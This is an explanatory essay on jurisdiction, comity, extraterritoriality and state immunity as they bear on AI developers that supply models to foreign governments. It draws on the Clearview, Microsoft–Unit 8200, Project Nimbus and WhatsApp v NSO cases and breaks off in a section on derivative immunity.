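# Can AI regulation reach developers whose customers are foreign states?

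## What the question asks and the legal terms it needs

Some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sell it to foreign governments. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, had customers in Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic when the UK's data protection regulator fined it in 2022, according to *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), an Upper Tribunal appeal ruling in the dispute that followed. Such sales raise a legal problem that sales to ordinary businesses do not. A regulator or court trying to hold the supplier to account may find that the supplier is abroad, that the harm happened abroad, or that judging the supplier means judging what a foreign government did with the product.

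Regulation here covers fines and orders from regulators, lawsuits by people who say the technology harmed them, and the export permission a supplier may need from its own government. The question is whether any of these can reach an AI developer whose customer is a foreign state, or whether the customer's sovereignty or the limits of the regulator's own law prevent this.

### One sale in three forms

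Suppose a developer in country A, the home state, has trained a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The developer supplies the model to the interior ministry of country B, the customer state. The ministry uses the model to read messages, social media posts and travel records, and to draw up lists of people for its officers to question. Some of those listed are exiles living in country C, the affected state, and the records concern what they do there.

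The developer can supply the model in three ways. Under hosted access, the model runs on servers that belong to the developer or its cloud partner, and the ministry sends queries and receives answers. Under on-premises deployment, the developer gives the ministry the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The ministry then runs the model on computers it controls and no longer needs the developer to answer each query. In a staffed system, the developer's engineers build the software that produces the lists and stay on to operate it for the ministry.

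The choice matters legally because it affects where the relevant conduct takes place, how long the developer takes part in it, and how closely the developer is tied to the state. An engineer who works under a ministry's orders looks more like its agent than a company that answers queries for a fee.

### Three powers called jurisdiction

Lawyers use the word jurisdiction for three powers of a state. Ryngaert (2021) takes the definitions in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* from the Restatement (Fourth), an influential summary of US foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law that applies to persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel people to comply with the law.

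Different rules govern each power, so a state can have one and lack the others. Country C might have a valid law against what the developer does but no court with power over the developer. Or it might have both but find none of the developer's assets within its borders to seize. On September 30, 2026, for example, a US district court dismissed a suit by journalists against NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, for lack of personal jurisdiction, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant, so the dismissal did not decide whether US law covered what NSO did.

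International law allows a state to make rules where it has a "genuine connection" with what it wants to regulate. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six traditional connections, three of which matter most. Territory covers persons and conduct inside the state's borders. Nationality covers the state's own citizens and companies wherever they act, and the United States uses it to forbid American businesses to bribe foreign officials. Effects cover conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home, which is how many states apply their competition laws to foreign cartels.

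In the running example, each of the three countries can cite at least one basis for jurisdiction. Country A can cite territory for what the developer does at home and nationality for what it does elsewhere. Country B can cite territory, because its ministry is there and, in an on-premises deployment, so are the computers. Country C can cite effects on its residents, if they are substantial enough. It might also invoke passive personality, which covers harm to a state's nationals abroad, but states widely accept that basis only for terrorist offences, and the exiles may not hold C's nationality. The two remaining bases are narrower. The protective principle covers conduct against a state's security, such as espionage, and universal jurisdiction covers offences such as torture and genocide.

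Even a territorial link can be too weak to establish a genuine connection. Ryngaert doubts that a foreign transaction has such a connection with the United States merely because the dollars cleared through a US bank account. A similar doubt would arise if a country's only link to the sale were a rented server on its territory that processed some of the ministry's queries.

### Comity

Customary international law, the unwritten law based on what states do and accept as binding, has no rule for which of several interested states takes priority. Much of states' restraint comes instead from comity, the respect that courts and legislatures have for other states' authority. In 1895, the US Supreme Court described comity as the recognition that one nation gives, within its territory, to another's legislative, executive or judicial acts. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on International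 Comity* finds that definition too narrow and prefers the Restatement's wording, "deference to foreign states that is not required by international law."

Comity is a principle behind many doctrines, but a court cannot dismiss a claim on comity alone, so a developer that pleads it has to name the rule it relies on. *International Comity in American Law* (Dodge 2015) traces nearly all the American rules that mediate between US law and foreign legal systems to comity, including the immunity of foreign states. The choice of rule matters because these rules do not all bind in the same way. In a 2017 judgment that the Upper Tribunal follows, Lord Sumption of the UK Supreme Court treated state immunity as an obligation under customary international law, and the act of state doctrine as something that international law at best permits. A country therefore breaks international law if it ignores state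 immunity, but only changes its own policy if it drops the act of state doctrine.

Scholars disagree about how far comity is voluntary. The Restatement (Third) of 1987 held that international law requires a state to weigh its own interest in regulating against other states' interests, and to hold back where regulation would be unreasonable. The Restatement (Fourth) of 2018 reduced this to a principle for interpreting US statutes. Ryngaert agrees that too few states follow such a practice for it to count as customary law, but he argues that a duty of reasonableness still follows from general principles of law, such as non-intervention and the ban on abuse of rights. He also worries about making reasonableness depend on what Congress wanted, since Congress can be expected to have American interests in mind. On Ryngaert's view, country C owes A and B a duty to weigh their interests against its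 own before it regulates the developer, whereas the Restatement (Fourth) recognizes no such duty in international law.

### The presumption that statutes stop at the border

A state may have the right to legislate for conduct abroad but not have used it. Many statutes contain no words about where they apply, and courts in the United States and the United Kingdom then presume that the legislature meant them to apply only within the country.

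The leading American statement of the presumption against extraterritoriality is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016). The European Community and 26 of its member states had sued a cigarette company under a US racketeering law over an alleged scheme to launder drug money through cigarette sales. The Court gave two reasons for the presumption: it avoids the friction of applying US law in other countries, and Congress usually has domestic concerns in mind when it legislates. Courts apply the presumption even where no foreign law conflicts with the American one.

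The test has two steps. First, the court looks for a clear, affirmative indication that the statute applies abroad. This is usually express wording, but context can be enough. The racketeering law had no such wording, but it incorporated other offences that plainly cover foreign conduct, and the Court held that its prohibitions extend abroad as far as those offences do. But the Court also held, by four votes to three, that private parties can sue under the law only for an injury inside the United States.

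If the court finds no indication that the statute applies abroad, it goes to step two and asks whether the case is a domestic one. To decide, it identifies the statute's "focus", meaning what Congress was concerned with, and looks at where the relevant conduct took place. The method comes from *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), a securities fraud case in which the alleged deception happened in Florida and the transactions in Australia. The Court decided that the statute's focus was the transaction, so the claim failed.

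In 2023 the Court tightened step two. *Abitron v. Hetronic* concerned foreign companies that put allegedly infringing trademarks on products made abroad, some of which ended up in the United States. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) explains that the likely focus of the trademark law, consumer confusion, was in the United States, but the defendants had acted elsewhere. The Court held, five to four, that some of the relevant conduct must take place on US territory, even if the law's focus is there.

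That result is awkward for an affected state. Suppose country C is the United States, and the exiles sue the developer there under a statute that gives no indication of foreign reach. The harm is in America, but the developer trained, sold and hosted the model elsewhere, so after *Abitron* the claim probably fails. Now suppose the United States is country A. If the developer hosts the model on American servers, its conduct at home continues with every query. If it sells the model for on-premises use, that conduct may end at delivery, and the outcome would depend on whether the court decides that the statute's focus is the supply of the model or its use. Critics object to how much this leaves to judges. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon* cites the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer's complaint that Congress must be emphatic at step one, while judges choose which domestic contacts count at step two.

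British courts start from the same presumption but have no two-step test. The main recent authority is the UK Supreme Court's *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021). The Serious Fraud Office was investigating the UK subsidiary of KBR, an American company, under a 1987 Act that lets it demand documents under threat of criminal penalties. At a meeting in London in July 2017, investigators handed an officer of the parent company a notice demanding material held in the United States. A lower court upheld the notice because it found a "sufficient connection" between the parent and the UK.

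The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. KBR, Inc had never carried on business in the UK, and the Act had no express words about foreign companies' documents abroad. The Act's history suggested that Parliament expected investigators to obtain foreign evidence by cooperating with other governments, under arrangements that carry safeguards. Adding a sufficient-connection test would have meant rewriting the statute. Lord Lloyd-Jones stated the general rule: "The more exorbitant the jurisdiction, the more is likely to be required" of the statute's wording.

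A regulator in country C's position, relying on an old statute against a foreign developer, should expect the same answer if it demands the developer's records of what the ministry asked the model to do. But the presumption is much weaker once the legislature has provided for the law to apply abroad. The Upper Tribunal made this point about data protection law, whose text gives it extraterritorial effect. Clearview argued that the tribunal should still choose the reading with the least foreign reach, but the judges refused and read the provision according to its purpose.

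### Four barriers and how they differ

A supplier may raise four barriers. The first, territorial scope, is the links to a country's territory that a law requires before it applies. Material scope is the kind of activity a law covers, wherever it happens. UK data protection law, for instance, doesn't cover what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes. State immunity is the rule that one country's courts may not try another state for its sovereign acts. The act of state doctrine is a court-made rule against judging the validity of a foreign government's official acts, whoever the defendant is. The table gives the American version, which the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on the Act of State Doctrine* sets out. British courts sometimes apply theirs to acts outside the foreign state's territory, but allow an exception for public policy.

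| Barrier | Who may invoke it | What the court must find | What follows if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| State immunity | The foreign state, for itself and for its servants and agents; in the UK also a separate entity, which may be a private company, for acts in the exercise of sovereign authority | The act was sovereign in character, whatever its purpose, and no exception applies | The court may not try that defendant for that act |
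| Act of state | Any party, including a private company | The case turns on the validity of an official act that a recognised foreign government carried out in its own territory | The court treats the act as valid and decides the case on that footing |
| Territorial scope | Any defendant | The territorial links that the law requires are missing | That law does not apply; another law, or another country's, still may |
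| Material scope | Any defendant | The activity is of a kind that the law does not cover | That law does not apply, wherever the activity took place |

Immunity is the most powerful of the four and the hardest for a private company to obtain. Even states do not always have it. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court denied it to Bahrain in a suit by exiled dissidents over spyware surveillance in Britain (Pundyk 2026, *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*).

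The barriers also differ in who can remove them. A legislature can extend the scope of its own statutes, as Congress did in 1991 when it applied US employment discrimination law to American citizens working abroad. Congress has also limited the act of state doctrine for some expropriations. But a country that abolished state immunity on its own would breach its obligations to other states.

A supplier without immunity can still win if the law does not cover its conduct. Members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement sued the American company Cisco in 2011, alleging that it had developed customised software for China's "Golden Shield" surveillance system at its California offices, and that the Chinese authorities used the system to find, arrest and torture believers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*. Cisco denies wrongdoing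 and says it does not customise products for repression. The plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute, which lets non-citizens bring some claims over violations of international law in US courts. On June 23, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled for Cisco. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) reports that the Court held that courts may not create new rights to sue over violations of international norms, and that there is no liability for aiding and abetting such violations.

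Both holdings concern the kind of claim the statute supports, so the case is about material scope in a broad sense. They don't give Cisco a share in China's immunity, and they don't depend on where Cisco did the work, which the plaintiffs said was partly in California. A developer in country A that built a staffed system for a ministry in country B could win in the same way if A's law did not cover helping a foreign state to commit abuses. Clearview never claimed to be its customers' agent either, yet in 2023 a British tribunal held that its work for them fell outside the material scope of data protection law. The Upper Tribunal set that ruling aside in 2025.

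## What AI developers supply to foreign governments, and what control they keep

An order to stop supplying a model achieves little if the developer can no longer cut off access. If country C's regulator orders the developer to cut off the ministry, the effect depends on where the model runs, who holds the weights, and what the developer has promised the ministry. The most detailed examples are two arrangements with Israel, parts of which have become public through leaks and company statements. Both combine data storage with AI services. Agreements built around a frontier model are newer, and OpenAI has a programme of them.

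### OpenAI's projects with governments

Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI wants ten projects with countries or regions in a first phase. The company offers local data centres and products adapted to local languages and needs, and governments pay part of the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*. In 2026 OpenAI extended the programme to education, health, disaster response and cybersecurity, and Singapore has joined the education part.

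Most of this has little to do with an interior ministry's list of exiles, but the programme's first deal is broader. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a large computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, coordinated with the US government and with partners including the American cloud company Oracle and the Emirati AI company G42. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to an Abu Dhabi government statement in Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the cluster would let every UAE government agency connect its data to the most advanced models, as w.media's *G42, OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, SoftBank Group and Cisco come together* reports. The research group Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction on November 18, 2026. Its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* names G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

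If the partners keep to that plan, the UAE would have hosted access to models running on its own territory. An Emirati agency would send queries without holding the weights, and the operators could close its account. But the building and the chips would be within the UAE's jurisdiction to enforce, so its government could order the operators to keep a service running or could take over the site itself. The location also matters for American law, because under the *Abitron* test a query answered by a server in Abu Dhabi is weaker evidence of conduct on US territory than one answered in Texas. The United States keeps some influence because the chips need its export permission.

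### Why control falls as the model moves to the customer

Under hosted access, the developer can record queries, screen them automatically for forbidden uses, refuse some of them, change the model or close the account. The developer loses most of this control in an on-premises deployment, because the queries stay on the ministry's computers. The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, and the ministry's copy keeps that training, but whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to remove it.

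A developer can keep some leverage over a ministry after delivering the software. The software might have to contact the developer's server periodically to confirm its licence, and the ministry may want repairs and newer versions. The licence check can't work on an isolated installation, which has no connection to outside networks. The ministry then depends on the developer only for repairs and newer versions, and the version it already has keeps working without them.

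Microsoft (2025) acknowledged this limit in a May 2025 statement about its dealings with Israel's Ministry of Defense. It said that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. Its reviews of the ministry's conduct did not cover either kind of use.

| Form of supply | Who holds the weights | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
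|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access from outside the customer state | The developer or its cloud partner | Queries and answers, unless a contract or its own policy prevents it | The whole service, unless a contract prevents it |
| Hosted access from a data centre in the customer state | The developer or its cloud partner, on machines within the state's reach | The same | The whole service, unless a contract prevents it or the state intervenes |
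| On-premises deployment with a connection | The customer | Whatever the customer lets the software report | Updates, support and perhaps the licence |
| Isolated on-premises deployment | The customer | Nothing, unless the customer shares it | Future updates and support |
| Staffed system | Depends on where the model runs | What its engineers learn and may pass on | Its engineers' work, and the service if it hosts the model |

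The table shows the most control that is technically possible, and companies often have less. A storage company can do its job without knowing what its customers' files contain, but a hosted model has to process the words of each query. A frontier developer is therefore better placed than a storage company to notice that a ministry is compiling a list of exiles. The developer largely loses that advantage if the ministry negotiates a promise that nobody at the company will store or read its queries.

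### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit

The May 2025 statement also reported that Microsoft and an outside firm had conducted a review, interviewing dozens of employees, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. The ministry was buying software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as translation. Microsoft described this as a standard commercial relationship under its usual acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct.

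On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published findings that the review had missed. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit roughly equivalent to the U.S. National Security Agency, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources.

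The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Engineers from both sides then built a customised, separate area of Azure for the unit. Israeli sources said the aim was to store "a million calls an hour." By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that the military often relied on them for arrests in the West Bank. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

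Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators did not open the ministry's stored content. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that, on principle, the company does not look at customers' content in this type of investigation. The investigators instead used Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records still supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. Smith acknowledged that the journalists'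 sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

On September 25, seven weeks after the story appeared, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions and some cloud storage and AI services, citing its ban on mass surveillance of civilians. The measure was narrow, as Microsoft kept its cybersecurity work for Israel, and +972 Magazine had earlier found that dozens of army units bought its cloud services. The affair also led to a complaint to Ireland's data protection regulator, because Microsoft had stored data in the European Union.

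Microsoft's move against Unit 8200 probably did not end the surveillance. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials told local media the unit had expected the move, had backed up the data and had lost no operational capability. Officials have a reason to play down the damage, but Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, also mentions press reports that Israel's defense ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. Covington's factual findings had not changed by then. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, and the company promised stricter reviews before signing national security contracts.

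Cutting off a hosted frontier model would hurt the ministry in country B more than losing storage hurt Unit 8200. The ministry can back up its own records but not the model's weights, which it never had. It would lose the use of the model at once and have to find another supplier or a model it could run itself. With an on-premises deployment, it would lose nothing on the day the developer announced the cutoff.

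### What Project Nimbus reportedly rules out

Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion Israeli government contract called Project Nimbus in 2021. They supply cloud computing and AI services to government bodies, including the military, from data centres they built in Israel. As with Stargate UAE, the suppliers run machines inside the customer state. They can technically switch off the service, but under the reported contract terms they have little freedom to do so.

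The best evidence concerns whose rules apply to the cloud services Israel buys under Project Nimbus. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reported that, according to a 63-page overview on Israel's public contracting portal, the services are governed only by an "adjusted" service agreement. A document about the contract's marketplace for other companies' software excludes restrictions of any kind, including "permitted use" rules. Google says the ministries agree to comply with its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Israel's finance ministry keeps the adjusted terms confidential, so outsiders cannot read them to settle the dispute.

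Google's own staff had expected the company to have little control. Before the bid, a company lawyer warned executives that they would have to accept a non-negotiable contract that the Israeli government could change on its own. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal report from the same period that predicted "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the services, and no right to restrict what the defence ministry or the security agency moved to the cloud. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. The Intercept had reported in 2022 that Google made its full range of cloud AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry. According to a later internal report, Israel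 can extend the contract for up to 23 years, and any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements is resolved in the government's favour.

The claim about suspension comes from leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. The *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on them in October 2025, in an article that The Wire republished. According to the documents, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even when it breaches their terms of service, and would face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they did. Shortly after the award, a finance ministry lawyer told reporters that the tender requirements barred the companies from ever ending the service, which supports the leak. Google declined to comment on which of Israel's demands it had accepted.

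The same documents set out a way to warn Israel about secret court orders. Courts sometimes make a cloud company hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. If this happens with Israel's data, Google or Amazon must pay Israel a sum in shekels within 24 hours, based on the dialling code of the country that issued the order. An American order (+1) means a payment of 1,000 shekels, and an Italian one (+39) means 3,900. If signalling the country would break the gag order, the company pays 100,000 shekels, which tells Israel that data was handed over but not to which country. Former US prosecutors told the *Guardian* that such signals might breach American law. Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations, and neither answered when asked whether it had ever used the code. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law was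 baseless.

Nimbus is also partly a staffed system. Google planned a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would train with government agencies, join in drills and receive information that they could not share with Google and that Google therefore could not act on. Several Microsoft employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists there, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use*, and Microsoft has since promised to review how it handles security clearances in certain countries. If a court in country C asked what the developer knew about the list of exiles, the engineers who knew most might owe B a legal duty not to answer.

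### Whether usage policies can stand in for regulation

A usage policy sets rules, usually in the contract, for what customers may do with a product. Companies point to them when critics ask who oversees their government customers. Berger makes a serious case for this kind of private control. A security agency's internal watchdogs are weak after a disaster such as the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and courts in many democracies defer to the executive on national security. The company that supplies the infrastructure may then be the only outside party able to refuse. Microsoft did refuse, within seven weeks, whereas the suit against Cisco took fifteen years to resolve.

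Microsoft acted only after journalists had found the evidence. Its first review found no breach, although its engineers had spent years building a cloud area for an intelligence unit. One source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what the unit wanted to store, because the unit had told them it had run out of room for audio files. A regulator with the power to demand documents or inspect servers could investigate without waiting for a leak.

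Government customers also obtain exceptions. The most important one allows any lawful use, which can look like a safeguard. According to Google's internal report, Nimbus customers may use the services for any purpose that doesn't violate the law that applies to them. Similar terms have spread in the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have all agreed to let the Pentagon use their products in classified systems for "any lawful purpose", and that Anthropic was the only AI lab to refuse. In that case the supplier and the customer at least share a legal system, with a legislature and courts that can restrain the customer. But when the customer is a foreign state, its government may itself write the law that limits its use. If country B has made it legal to monitor exiles, its ministry complies with such a clause no matter how much the monitoring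 harms country C's residents. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) commits the company to respect local laws when it adapts its products to a country, which is reasonable for a school but gives little protection against a security ministry.

Even a strict policy needs someone able and willing to enforce it. A contract normally gives rights only to those who sign it, so the exiles in country C usually cannot sue over a breach of the developer's agreement with the ministry. The developer may choose to keep a large customer rather than enforce the agreement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote to Google and Amazon about Nimbus in late 2024. More than a year and a half later, it reported that Amazon had ignored its letters and that Google had repeatedly promised a reply but taken no meaningful action. Google's lawyer expected the company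 to have almost no ability to claim damages under Nimbus if Israel broke the rules on permitted use, while Israel could reportedly seek penalties if Google enforced them.

Competition weakens the policies further. Google and Amazon reportedly won Nimbus over Microsoft partly because they accepted the Israeli terms, and Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon's cloud. Berger expects that if cut-offs became common, security agencies might avoid relying on private suppliers, particularly foreign ones. A ministry that wants a frontier model has an obvious precaution, which is to insist on receiving the weights. Berger suggests that American lawmakers consider whether public bodies should oversee companies' decisions to cut off a state, though he warns that hasty rules could do harm.

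Policies and internal reviews may still help in court, because they can show what a company knew. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept in 2025 that plaintiffs might have a case if Google knew, or should have known, of a risk that its software would be used for serious abuses. Google's internal report would be useful evidence of what it knew. The Cisco ruling has since barred aiding-and-abetting claims under the US Alien Tort Statute, so plaintiffs would need to sue under a different law that takes such knowledge into account.

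Israeli officials planned for both company decisions and foreign court orders. According to the leaked documents, they feared that Google or Amazon might cut off service under pressure from employees or shareholders, so the contract banned suspension and set penalties for it. They also feared lawsuits in Europe. In 2022 the Justice Ministry noted that French and German laws require companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and that such laws could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. Because a contract could not ban those orders, the officials could only require the companies to resist them and give warning. They accepted that an American order might force a company to choose between "violating the contract or violating their legal obligations."

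## State immunity: can a private supplier share its customer's protection?

State immunity, unlike a supply contract, can stop a foreign court from making an order against the supplier. The ministry in country B may well have that protection, and the developer would like to share it. A private party that claims immunity because it acted for a state is claiming what lawyers call derivative immunity.

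### Buying is commercial, policing is sovereign

American courts have recognised foreign states' immunity since 1812, when Chief Justice John Marshall based it on the "perfect equality and absolute independence of sovereigns." Judges later left the decision to the State Department, which generally recommended immunity for any friendly government. In the early 1950s the department adopted the restrictive theory, under which a state is immune for its public acts but not for strictly commercial ones. Under diplomatic pressure, it still recommended immunity in some commercial cases. Congress therefore passed the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA) of 1976, which wrote the restrictive theory into law and gave the decision to the courts, as Judge Danielle Forrest recounts in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group Technologies* (2021). The UK followed with the State Immunity Act 1978.

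Both Acts make foreign states immune, with listed exceptions, but they treat companies differently. Under the FSIA, "foreign state" includes any "agency or instrumentality", meaning a separate legal person that is either an organ of the state or majority-owned by it. The definition excludes American companies and companies created under the law of a third country. An instrumentality is immune unless an exception applies. Under section 14(2) of the British Act, by contrast, a "separate entity" is immune only if the case concerns something it did "in the exercise of sovereign authority" and the state itself would have been immune in the same circumstances.

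The commercial exceptions depend on the kind of act the state performed, not its purpose. In 1992 the US Supreme Court remarked that even a contract to buy bullets is commercial, because private companies buy goods in the same way. The American exception also requires a link to the United States, such as commercial activity or a direct effect there. Section 3 of the British Act covers "any contract for the supply of goods or services" and does not exclude police or military purchases. If the ministry stopped paying for the model, it probably could not plead immunity against the developer's claim.

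A state can, however, be immune from suit over how it uses the model. In 1993 the US Supreme Court found Saudi Arabia immune from a suit by an American hospital employee, who said that Saudi police had jailed and beaten him for reporting safety hazards. The Court reasoned that only a state has police powers, however badly its police behave. A state that uses a model to list exiles for officers to question is also exercising those powers.

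### The argument a supplier makes

A developer that wants to share the ministry's immunity has to establish three things:

1. The ministry is immune for the surveillance.
2. The developer acted for the ministry.
3. A case against someone who acted for a state is, in law, a case against the state.

The argument has a sound reason behind it: a government can act only through people and companies, so its immunity would give it little protection if claimants could sue its officials or contractors instead. In 2006 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted this reasoning when it dismissed claims against Saudi officials whom British men accused of torture. As the Upper Tribunal recounts, Lord Bingham held that claimants cannot get around a state's immunity by suing its servants or agents, and that the state need not show the agents followed their instructions.

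The argument can still fail at any of the three points. The ministry's own immunity has exceptions, and British judges have applied one of them to spyware.

It is hard to show that a company selling one product to many governments acts as their agent, and suppliers usually prefer to present themselves as independent of their customers. NSO Group said that it only gave advice and technical support in setting up Pegasus, and that its customers operated the software themselves. That account helps a supplier deny responsibility for abuses, but it undercuts any claim that the supplier was acting for the state. Clearview also stressed its independence from its customers when it argued for a comity exception in data protection law.

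Not every case against a supplier is a case against the state. If a court in country C fines the developer for its own breach of a hacking law, the court hasn't ordered the ministry to pay or do anything. The ministry may lose a supplier, but state immunity doesn't protect it from that loss.

### WhatsApp v NSO Group

The most important ruling on the supplier's argument came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. WhatsApp and its parent company, Facebook, had sued NSO in California in October 2019. They alleged that NSO had sent malicious code through WhatsApp's servers to about 1,400 phones so that someone could spy on their users. They sued under federal and Californian computer-crime statutes, and for breach of contract and trespass. WhatsApp wanted damages and an order keeping NSO off its servers.

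NSO asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had acted at the direction of its government customers, which it said included Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico. It could not use the FSIA because it was neither owned by a state nor an organ of one, so it relied on judge-made common law. In *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010), the US Supreme Court had held that the FSIA does not cover individual foreign officials and that any immunity they have comes from common law. NSO argued that it should have the same immunity as those officials because it too fell outside the FSIA and had acted for foreign governments.

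The trial court rejected the claim because NSO had not shown that a judgment against it would enforce a rule of law against a foreign state. In November 2021 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result on a much broader ground. Judge Forrest wrote that *Samantar* could not help NSO, because the FSIA does not address individual officials but does address companies at length. She reasoned that Congress, by defining which companies count as part of a foreign state, had excluded all others. A company outside that definition, she concluded, "cannot claim foreign sovereign immunity."

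Forrest also noted that NSO's argument would lead to an odd result. A state-owned company loses its immunity when it acts commercially, and so does the state. If private companies could turn to common law, a company with weak ties to a state might be immune for commercial conduct when the state itself was not. How NSO's customers used Pegasus made no difference to the company's immunity claim, even though law enforcement is a sovereign function. The judges also found no record that the State Department had ever recommended this kind of immunity for a foreign private company.

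A weak point in this reasoning is that Congress defined which companies count as part of a state but did not expressly address private companies that act for one. NSO argued that the common law therefore still applied to such companies, as it does to officials. The odd result Forrest described is only a partial answer to this argument, because a court could recognise common-law immunity for private agents and still refuse it for commercial acts.

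NSO Group (2022) petitioned the US Supreme Court to take the case, framing the question as whether private agents of foreign governments could "never under any circumstances" seek common-law immunity. In its reply brief, NSO Group (2022) warned that the ruling covered every contractor that provides humanitarian aid, medical care or military support. It argued that if foreign courts copied the ruling, American firms that supply the US government would face lawsuits around the world.

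The Supreme Court asked for the US government's opinion. The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court, disagreed with the Ninth Circuit's blanket rule but advised the Court not to hear the case, noting that no foreign government had requested immunity for NSO (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Supreme Court Denies Cert in NSO v. WhatsApp*). The Court refused to hear it on January 9, 2023 (SCOTUSblog, *NSO Group Technologies Limited v. WhatsApp Inc*). The Transnational Litigation Blog post's author, who had joined a brief against NSO, thinks the company would have lost under common law too, since neither the practice of states nor any American case supports its claim.

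Such a refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in force without endorsing it. The Ninth Circuit's rule binds federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, but not federal courts outside the circuit. The Solicitor General's objection may reflect NSO's point about contractors, since the United States uses many of them abroad and would want foreign courts to treat them well.

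Even a failed immunity claim can help a supplier by delaying the case. Immunity protects against the trial itself, so a defendant may appeal immediately if the trial court rejects the claim. WhatsApp's case against NSO was more than three years old when the Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal, and NSO later lost the case.

### When an agent does share the immunity

Some companies have won the immunity that NSO was denied. Vance International, an American security firm, was guarding a Saudi princess in California when it refused to promote one of its guards, Nyla Butters, who sued for sex discrimination. Vance answered that Saudi officers had made the decision because they considered it unacceptable for a woman to do the job. In *Butters v. Vance International* (2000), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Vance shared Saudi Arabia's immunity. American contractors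 already had some protection when they carried out the US government's orders, and the court extended it to an American company carrying out a foreign state's orders.

*Butters* is the best American precedent for a developer, but it is narrow because the company had obeyed a specific instruction from a single state that had decided how to protect its royal family. Forrest questions how much of the reasoning survives, because the Supreme Court held in 2014 that a foreign sovereign's claim to immunity must rest on the text of the FSIA.

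In the next American case, Elliott Broidy, an American businessman and critic of Qatar, alleged that Qatar's agents had hacked his computers. He sued three Americans and their consulting firm. The D.C. Circuit (2021) described the defendants' alleged role as passing the stolen emails to journalists and public relations people. The defendants admitted none of this, but argued that if Broidy's account was right, they had worked for Qatar and were immune.

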